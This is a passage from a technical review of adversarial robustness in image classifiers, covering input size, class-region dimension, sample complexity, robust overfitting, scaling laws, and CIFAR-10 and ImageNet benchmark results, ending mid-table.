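If the networks had kept the same robustness per pixel, the L2 distance would have grown 6.25-fold between the smallest and largest images. Under the √d rule for random weights, it would have stayed the same. It actually grew by a factor of 2.6 on Food-30, 1.6 on VegSeed and 1.3 on ResynthDB, which is more than under the √d rule but well short of what pure enlargement would allow.

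Some individual networks did worse. On ResynthDB, the L2 distance for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 0.80 to 0.32. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that size matters more when the classifier relies on weak cues, and the traces that distinguish one image generator from another may be very faint.

Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison of input sizes, because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every size. On the other datasets, the most robust design changed with size. At the largest size on ResynthDB, the most robust network relied on JPEG compression, a type of defence that can shatter gradients and look stronger than it is.

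Their adversarial training also differs from that of Mądry and colleagues. They started from an ordinarily trained network and continued training it on a mixture of altered and unaltered images. Their attack had in effect no perturbation budget and stopped as soon as the network made a mistake, so the network trained on images just across its decision boundary, not on the worst images within a fixed distance. Because this training has no target level of robustness, the results don't show how PGD training with a fixed L∞ budget would behave as images grow.

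The averaging argument shows that a large part of the loss of robustness was avoidable. A network for 256 × 256 photographs could average each four-by-four block and pass the result to a network trained at 64 × 64. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so on Food-30 this combination should withstand about 4.5 grey levels per value, compared with 2.4 for the network trained at 256 × 256. The 4.5 figure is approximate because the researchers shrank their images by a slightly different method. The combination would also have the small network's clean accuracy, which is usually lower. The networks lost robustness because they learned to use finer detail, which the larger input didn't force them to do.

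The results for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, show the same trend. Its image encoder always receives 224 × 224 pixels, so smaller photographs are enlarged first and larger ones reduced. Yet the change needed to fool the undefended CLIP classifier on Food-30 fell from 0.51 grey levels per value for the smallest photographs to 0.20 for the largest. The encoder's input size cannot explain this drop, since it never changed. The cause may be the finer detail in the larger photographs or the finer changes an attacker can make to them.

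Making a classifier give a particular wrong label takes surprisingly little more change to the image than making it give any wrong label. On Food-30, a targeted attack needed 3.6 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at 64 × 64, and 2.6 times at 400 × 400. The researchers also proved that if each label's region fills at least a thousandth of the cube, an extra L2 distance of about 1.5 is enough to reach any chosen label from most points, whatever the cube's dimension. For real images, this theorem has the same weakness as the untargeted one, because it assumes that the density of each class stays bounded.

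### How much of image space does each label fill?

Most of the inputs that a network assigns to a class are nothing like photographs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as all the images it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the cat region, for example, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network labels the image a cat with 90% confidence.

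They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is only 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

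Each class region of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072. Real photographs of one class had about 10 by the same measure and about 20 by another. On ImageNet, the regions of an ordinary ResNet-50 had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, while real photographs of one class had about 20 by the participation ratio. So the input grew 49-fold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, but the dimension of a class of real photographs about doubled. CLIP's regions were just as large, even for a meaningless string of letters in place of a caption.

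Salvatore and colleagues argue that these huge regions cause adversarial examples. If the cat region extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog must be close to it. They support this with a simplified model, in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D-dimensional space. The squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid, counting only the part at right angles to it, averages (D − d)/6. On CIFAR-10, that is 509 for a region with 20 dimensions and only 2 for one with 3,060.

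If the argument is right, more robust networks should have smaller regions. The researchers compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, and found a clear negative correlation between the dimension of the regions and robust accuracy. The most robust networks had regions with about 250 dimensions on average, still far more than real photographs have. Random samples from most networks' regions looked like noise. But in a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the three smallest regions, with 80 to 140 dimensions, looked recognisably like a deer, a dog and a horse. The same correlation appeared among robust ImageNet networks.

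The correlation does not show that large regions cause the weakness. The reverse is also plausible, because a robust network changes its answer slowly, so noise has to change a lot before the network becomes confident. The sampling method makes this hard to rule out, since pure noise already fills nearly all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change makes a fragile network 90% confident, the sample is still almost pure noise and its measured dimension is almost as high. A high dimension and a short distance to the region may therefore both measure the same fragility.

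The 90% threshold may also strengthen the correlation. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. An image must therefore be unusually convincing to pass the threshold for a robust network, while an everyday image can pass it for an ordinary one. This could make the robust network's regions look smaller.

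The ellipsoid model provides a causal link, but it assumes that the regions are randomly positioned ellipsoids, and real regions may look quite different. A more direct test would be to train networks to have smaller regions and see whether they become more robust. None of the 18 networks was trained this way, and they also differed in design, training data and training method, each of which can affect robustness on its own.

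## How much data, model size and compute does robustness take?

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since 2017, mostly because researchers trained larger networks for longer on far more images. Further gains now take far more computation. By one estimate, matching human accuracy on attacked images would take about a billion times the computation used for the model that held the record in 2024.

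### Why robust learning needs more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suspected that robustness on CIFAR-10 carried over poorly from training images to new ones because the training set was too small. They tested this on an invented task where they could prove how many examples a learner needs.

Each input in the task is a list of d numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Inputs labeled +1 have an average of θ, a fixed list whose entries are about 1 in size, and inputs labeled −1 have an average of −θ. Every entry also contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which grows in proportion to the fourth root of d. The noise makes any single entry a poor guide to the label, but a classifier can still recover the label by adding up evidence from all the entries.

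One example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result, which is θ plus noise, as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input, the θ parts contribute about d to the score of the correct label, while the noise parts largely cancel.

An attacker can stop them from cancelling. As with any linear classifier, a budget of ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. Most of that sum is noise, roughly σ per weight, so the damage is about εσd and exceeds d once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging n examples cuts the noise in each weight to σ/√n, and the score then survives if

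n is at least about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d

For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore takes √d times as many examples as standard learning, up to a constant factor. √d is 28 for an input the size of an MNIST digit, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

No learning algorithm can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues prove that any classifier trained on fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples will get close to half of the attacked inputs wrong, which is no better than always giving the same label. With so few examples, even the best estimate of each entry of θ is close to zero. The attacker can subtract that estimate without exceeding the budget, and those examples then can't be used to tell new inputs from the two classes apart.

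Their second task is closer to MNIST. Each entry is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need about √d examples to be robust. But a classifier that first replaces each entry with its sign undoes every change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough.

The experiments supported this. Fixing the first layer of an MNIST network to threshold filters greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed, and at a perturbation budget of 0.1 the network was almost as robust as the best networks of the time, even without adversarial training. The same filters made no clear difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

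### Robust overfitting

A network can also lose robustness by training too long on the same images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and tracked accuracy on attacked test photographs. Accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the learning rate was first lowered at epoch 100. By the end of training it had dropped to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training photographs had kept falling. They found this robust overfitting on every dataset they tried.

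| Dataset | L∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Much of the apparent progress since 2017 came from stopping training at the right moment. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% under the same attack, and plain PGD training matched that when Rice and colleagues stopped it early. When they let TRADES run to the end, it fell to 49.4%. They chose the stopping point using the test images, which raises the early-stopped figures a little, but far too little to explain the 8.2-point drop.

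They also tried larger networks, penalties on large weights and several ways of distorting the training images, but none worked better than early stopping. Only adding unlabelled photographs from elsewhere gave a more robust network, and only at some points in training, because the results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

### The law of robustness

Adversarial training also seems to need larger networks, as the capacity experiments of Mądry and colleagues suggested. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a theoretical reason. Fitting n training examples takes about n parameters, but they prove that fitting them smoothly takes about nd. If a function with p parameters fits the examples, its Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which its output can change, must satisfy

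L ≥ √(nd/p), up to constants and logarithms

With only n parameters, L is at least about √d, so a small change to the input can change the output a lot. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Small changes to the parameters change the function only slightly, and no parameter is enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. The data may also be a mixture of several groups that each satisfy this.
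- The labels contain some noise, and the function fits them more closely than it could without fitting part of that noise.

The proof starts with a single smooth function and random labels of +1 and −1. Because of isoperimetry, the function can't be near +1 on a large share of the inputs and near −1 on another large share. One of the two shares is smaller than about e^(−d/L²), so the function fits all n labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A larger family of functions is more likely to contain one that fits, but the number of truly different functions grows only exponentially with p, so p must be at least about nd/L² for a fit to be likely.

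Having enough parameters doesn't make a network robust. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function with n(d + 1) parameters that puts a small smooth bump around each training example. It fits every label with a low Lipschitz constant, but it outputs zero away from the bumps, so it would be useless on new images.

They also compare the law with real networks, a comparison they call "highly speculative". They guess that MNIST's 60,000 training digits vary in 15 to 150 dimensions rather than 784. The law then requires one to ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest robust networks of the time had at most about one billion. Changing the guessed dimension can change these predictions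 by a factor of ten or more. The theorem also concerns L2 changes and training error, whereas the experiments measured L∞ robustness on test images.

The result depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and obtains a general law for bounded data of about √(n/p), without the factor d. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, shows that a weaker kind of concentration is enough for the full law, but only up to roughly 61 parameters per training example, counting a logarithmic factor. Beyond that, the guarantee weakens, and a smooth fit may need only about n√d parameters. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs, n√d is about 3 million and nd is about 150 million.

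The law also does not apply to a network that does not fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and see the early-stopping results of Rice and colleagues as confirmation.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy for their wide network at 8/255, and AutoAttack gives 44.04%. The table shows the main improvements since then, using the lowest accuracy that RobustBench lists for each network. In the network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the layer width as a multiple of a standard ResNet's.

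| Year | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10, PGD training | None | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | None | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra photographs | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated images | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million better generated images | 70.69% |
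| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16, redesigned | 50 million generated images | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated images | 73.71% |

The first nine points came without extra images, and experiments by Rice and colleagues suggest that early stopping explains most of them. Extra photographs then made the largest difference, adding 8.7 points to the 57.14% that the 2020 paper's WideResNet-70-16 reached when trained on CIFAR-10 alone. By 2021, generated images had replaced the photographs. A better image generator added another 4.6 points with half as many images, and redesigning the network added 0.4.

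Small networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone have hardly improved. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training and got 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the 2017 network. Their addition, which rescales the signals inside the network, raised this to 47.28%. RobustBench lists a similar small network at 58.50% after training with 100 million generated images.

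The 73.71% network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* also ranked it first in June 2026, and *Lipschitz Thinking* called it the state of the art in October 2026. One later entry, MeanSparse, modified that network and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack designed to get through the modification cut this to 73.10%, below the original network's score. RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under the strongest known attack to prevent a defence from ranking first by resisting only AutoAttack.

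At least one published result is higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which ones to combine. Researchers had thought this design needed too much data for CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues used 50 million generated images and trained for longer than usual. Their mid-sized transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000, and the larger one reached 72.17% after 2,000 and 74.97% after 10,000. RobustBench did not list the result in April 2026, so outside researchers may have tested it less.

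### Why generated images help

Wu and colleagues also varied the share of generated images while keeping the network, the attack and the length of training the same. They measured robustness with 40-step PGD, which is slightly weaker than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
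| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The network trained only on generated images beat the one trained only on real photographs by almost 17 points. Both scores come from the end of training, so the score for real photographs probably includes a loss from robust overfitting. A network that sees the same 50,000 photographs a thousand times can memorise how to resist attacks on each one, which is much harder with 50 million images.

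The result is surprising because the image generator, a diffusion model, had learned only from CIFAR-10's training photographs. In the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, training on generated images could not overcome the lower bound, which applies to every way of using the examples, including fitting a generator to them first. The 50,000 photographs must therefore have contained more information about robust classification than earlier adversarial training had extracted, so a shortage of examples can't have been the whole reason the 2017 network stopped below 50%.

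Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use a diffusion model's internal representations as well as its generated images. During adversarial training, an extra loss term encourages the classifier's representation of an attacked image to resemble the diffusion model's representation of a slightly noisy copy of the original. This improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, beyond the gain from generated images. A simple classifier built on the diffusion model's representations resisted small changes better than an ordinary network did, but still needed adversarial training to compete when larger changes were allowed.

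Certified defences benefit from more data too. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports gains of up to eight points in certified accuracy from generated images, and cites a CIFAR-10 study in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

### Scaling laws

To find out how far this could go, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula to the loss on test photographs:

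L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the part of the loss that a larger network would remove.
- D is the number of training images, and B/D^β is the part that more images would remove.
- E is the loss that remains however large the network and the training set become.

B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The fitted value of E was 0.56 for one of the best generators and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one.

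The fit implies that N and D should grow at about the same rate, and that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a smaller network with the same computation as the 70.69% network. It had 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and reached 71.59%. They then used more computation to set the 73.71% record with a network that processed 500 million images in training, some more than once.

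Training took about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data, counted in images. The usual estimate for a language model is 6 × N × D, with D counted in words or parts of words. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine because it includes a ten-step attack on every image. Most of the remaining difference comes from the convolutional layers, which reuse each weight at many positions in the image.

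Training the record network took more than 10²¹ operations. By the formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect generated images. Reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024. If the network and the training set grew by the same factor, each would have to be roughly 30,000 times larger than it was for the record.

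The formula works well near the data it was fitted to. It predicted the loss for two image generators left out of the fit, and networks trained according to it beat the earlier record. But the largest run used in the fit took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the estimate of 10³⁰ extrapolates by a factor of four billion. Close to a plateau, a small error in the predicted accuracy also causes a very large error in the estimated computation.

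The plateau depends partly on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law without the floor E. For the generator with a floor of 0.56 in the other formula, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below that floor. The measurements aren't enough to tell which formula is right. A different network design could also change the constants, since all the fitted runs used WideResNets. The transformer of Wu and colleagues scored 1.3 points above the record after a similar number of training images, if an epoch means 50,000 images as usual. The gain is modest, but it shows that the formula doesn't set a limit for other designs.

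Scaling up ordinary training gives weaker evidence, because it involves no worst-case attack. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing ImageNet classifiers, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against visible changes such as geometric masks, blur and changes of artistic style. The attack success rate was 3.2 points lower for a tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for a tenfold increase in model size. The two effects overlap, since larger models tended to have more data. Careful selection of the images also seemed to matter, since the most robust model, DINOv2-G, narrowly beat models trained on about 155 times as many images. These results don't show how the models would do against PGD with a fixed budget.

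### How well do people do on the attacked photographs?

The record network misclassified 2,629 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these photographs and got about 64% right on average, while GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, got 44%. The team members scored about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions, so the attack caused most of their mistakes, and the rest came from photographs that were hard to begin with.

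If people classified all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. This matches the predicted plateau of about 90%, but the sample was only three people from one team, so the match could be a coincidence.

Bartoldson and colleagues then identified the attacked images that no longer fit their label. They counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set, compared with people's overall error rate of 9.5%. In 39% of the invalid images, most people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like an object of the wrong class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

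A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore the wrong goal. A network could in principle score above 90%, but only by keeping the original label on images that people now read differently, as the most robust MNIST networks do. The human figure may also overestimate human robustness, because the attack was aimed at the network, and one aimed at people might fool them more often.

### Can AI systems find better training methods?

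Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better network designs, because scaling alone takes too much compute. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can invent such methods. Eight of its 140 research tasks cover trustworthy machine learning, including robust training. An agent gets working code and at least three strong human-designed methods, and may change only the part under study. It can't improve its score by enlarging the network or editing the test, and its method has to work in at least three settings.

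On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. The researchers combine the settings with a geometric mean, so an agent that scores 0.8 in one setting and 0.2 in another gets 0.4, less than the best human method. They ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the full benchmark of 140 tasks and found them far from reliably beating the human methods. The agents were better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones, and more computation or background material did not remove the gap. Much stronger models have come out since.

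## How well does adversarial training work on ImageNet?

Adversarial training now works on ImageNet, but only against small changes to the image. In early 2018, every published ImageNet defence failed on about 99% of photographs under strong multi-step attacks. By 2024, the best network had 71% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations limited to 4/255.

### The first attempts

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an Inception v3 network on 50 machines. They altered half the images in each batch with a one-step attack towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. They varied the budget at random up to 16/255, because a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget. The table compares this network with an ordinary one, under the one-step attack and a many-step version of it.

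| Budget | One step, ordinary | One step, adversarially trained | Many steps, ordinary | Many steps, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30.8% | 73.5% | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| 4/255 | 27.2% | 74.0% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 8/255 | 27.2% | 74.5% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 16/255 | 29.5% | 73.9% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The trained network scored 77.6% on unaltered photographs and did almost as well under the one-step attack, but the training hardly helped against the many-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step attacks, but this didn't make the network more robust, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

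### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, were the first to run PGD training at ImageNet scale, using 53 GPUs for about six days. They allowed changes of up to 16/255, four times the limit that later became standard. But they tested only targeted attacks, because ImageNet has many similar classes and they didn't consider mistaking one breed of dog for a very similar one a meaningful failure.

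PGD training on a mixture of altered and unaltered images gave 3.9% accuracy under these attacks, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% when they also penalized the difference between the network's scores (its "logits") for an image and for its altered copy.

Four months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) lowered the accuracy to 0.6% at the same budget with a targeted attack. The attack produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time, and an untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%. The main difference was that Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, while Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten. The penalty had made the loss bumpier around the images, so finding adversarial examples took more steps, but they still existed.

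The refutation did not directly test the published 27.9% figure. Engstrom and colleagues attacked the networks that Kannan's team had released, and the team replied that the figure came from other, unreleased networks.

Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the method for training partly on unaltered images and for using targeted attacks in training, since both depart from the min-max objective. Training partly on unaltered images can't by itself make a defence fail, because TRADES does so too and has remained robust.

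### Fewer steps and a better start

Adversarial training is especially compute-intensive on ImageNet because the photographs are so large. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Shortcuts such as "free" adversarial training reduce the computation, but researchers mostly applied them to small networks and datasets.

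Short attacks were enough for training at the smaller budget of 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared attacks of different lengths at this budget. A small network trained for 50 epochs reached 46.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with one-step training and 47.5% with two-step training. In a longer run, using three steps instead of two added 0.7 points.

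Starting from a network already trained to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs, instead of from random weights, mattered more. It also let Singh and colleagues distort the training photographs heavily, for example by blending two images. Such distortions had made earlier attempts at adversarial training collapse. The table shows the effect of adding one change at a time to two small networks, a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional design) and a vision transformer. Both begin with a convolutional stem, a few layers of small filters that shrink the photograph gradually. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

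| Training | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 64.2%, 37.6% | 62.8%, 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 69.1%, 42.2% | 71.2%, 44.3% |
| Add heavy distortions | 69.1%, 47.5% | 69.9%, 44.0% |
| Train for 300 epochs | 72.7%, 49.5% | 72.5%, 48.1% |

These changes added 12 to 14 points of robust accuracy without new photographs. Short training also seems to have lowered early results. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 38.6% for Swin-B, a transformer that compares patches within small windows, after ten epochs of adversarial training. For the ARES benchmark, Chang Liu, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues trained the same design for 300 epochs and reached 56.2%. The two recipes differed in other ways, so not all of the 17.6-point difference came from longer training.

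### A billion photographs from the web

Wang and colleagues scaled the method up by reducing the computation needed for most of the training. In the first stage, the network trains on shrunken photographs against a weak attack of one or two steps. A much shorter second stage uses full-size photographs and three-step PGD. For a mid-sized transformer, shrinking the first-stage photographs from 224 to 112 pixels a side cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only two points. Robust accuracy was 39.3% without the second stage and 52.5% with it.

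Web photographs come with captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each altered photograph with its caption, using a frozen text model from the CLIP family. The table shows the effects of larger networks and more images, measured with 20-step PGD at 4/255.

| Network | Dataset added to ImageNet | Images processed in the first stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
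| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

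Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points when training on ImageNet's own 1.28 million photographs, but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K and longer training. Large networks therefore needed more images before their size helped much, as Bartoldson and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10.

### Records at 4/255

The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for some of the main ImageNet networks. The last two learned from DataComp-1B as well as ImageNet.

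| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ResNet-50 | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| 2022 | Swin-B | 74.4% | 38.6% |
| 2023 | XCiT-L12 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| 2023 | ViT-B | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L, Singh and colleagues | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| 2023 | Swin-L, ARES | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| 2024 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| 2024 | ViT-H, Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 69.8% |
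| 2024 | ViT-g, Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the highest published figure, 71.54% under AutoAttack, in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They trained on generated images and presumably tested at the same budget. Their lead over ViT-g would amount to 27 of the 5,000 photographs that RobustBench uses. Pan, Tang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RobustBench*, warn that generated training images can closely resemble the test images and so inflate measured robustness.

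None of the networks above 70% had appeared on RobustBench's ImageNet ranking by July 2026, so they have probably had less outside testing than the leading CIFAR-10 networks. The top entry was still the Swin-L with MeanSparse, at 62.1%. That figure may also be too high, because an attack designed for MeanSparse eliminated the method's gain on CIFAR-10.

### Twice the budget

The best ImageNet networks score almost as high as the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71%, but the two tests are very different. On ImageNet, the attacker may change each pixel value by only half as much, which makes the test easier, but the network has to choose among a hundred times as many classes, which makes it harder.

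At the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, ImageNet accuracy is far lower. Singh and colleagues tested one of their larger networks, a ConvNeXt-B trained at 4/255, at several budgets:

| Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.9% |
| 2/255 | 66.9% |
| 4/255 | 56.1% |
| 6/255 | 43.8% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% |

Another 25 epochs of training at 8/255 gave a network of this design 33.2% robust accuracy and 71.7% clean accuracy. The previous best robust accuracy at that budget was 28.7%, and an older ResNet-50 had reached 19.7%. Networks on the scale of ViT-g would probably do better, but we can't tell by how much from a high score at 4/255. In 2018, Kannan and colleagues attempted 16/255, which is twice the 8/255 budget.

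### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unaltered photographs than ordinary networks do. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that no training method can always avoid this. They proved it for an invented task with one strong feature and many weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh later used the same kind of task to compare norms.

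Suppose the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and there are 1,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.1 in the direction of the right label and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 can move those averages to 0.1 in the wrong direction, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. The theorem implies that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy in this example has at most 19% robust accuracy.

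The proof does not establish whether photographs are like this. If the classes lie in small regions that are far enough apart, as in the theorem of Pal and colleagues, one classifier can be both accurate and robust. Other researchers attribute the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to the training. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines CIFAR-10 photographs that a network classifies correctly but that a change of less than 0.8/255 can push across a decision boundary. Weakening the training attack on these photographs hardly affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy, while weakening it on the other photographs reduced robustness a lot.

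One group of researchers concludes that full-strength attacks on borderline images complicate the decision boundary for little benefit. Their training method uses weaker attacks on those images, and it improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Part of the accuracy loss therefore comes from how researchers train the models, though some of it may be unavoidable.

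*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss for 186 robust models on RobustBench. The table shows their average gap, in points, to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design and to the best ordinary model of any design.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Behind a similar design | Behind the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
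| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 29.5 |

The comparison with similar designs better isolates the effect of adversarial training. The best ordinary ImageNet model, CoCa, scores 91.0%, but it was trained on billions of other images, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra data. For some ImageNet networks, though, Bunzel took the ordinary score from an older training recipe, which probably makes the loss in accuracy look too small. On CIFAR-100, the gap falls to 14.0 points for the ten models with an exact match in design.

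The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, while those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. ViT-g, which was not in the comparison, scores 83.9%, slightly above the 82.6% median of the ordinary models that Bunzel collected. More data can thus make up for the accuracy lost to adversarial training, although a fairer comparison would be with an ordinary ViT-g trained on the same billion photographs.

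### Changes that the training left out

Researchers usually train ImageNet networks against L∞ changes and then also test them in other norms, typically with a budget of 2 in L2 and 75 in L1. The L2 budget lets an attacker change four of an image's 150,528 values from minimum to maximum, and the L1 budget lets them change 75. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for networks trained only at 4/255 in L∞.

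| Network | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
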